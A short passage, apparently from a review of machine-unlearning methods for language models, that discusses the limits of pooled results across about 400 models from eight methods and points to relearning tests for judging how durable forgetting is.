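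These figures pool roughly 400 models from eight methods, including NPO and SimNPO but not weighted gradient ascent, token-wise NPO or SatImp. They can't show whether a particular weight makes forgetting more durable. The relearning tests by Yin and colleagues, described earlier, come closer to answering that question.
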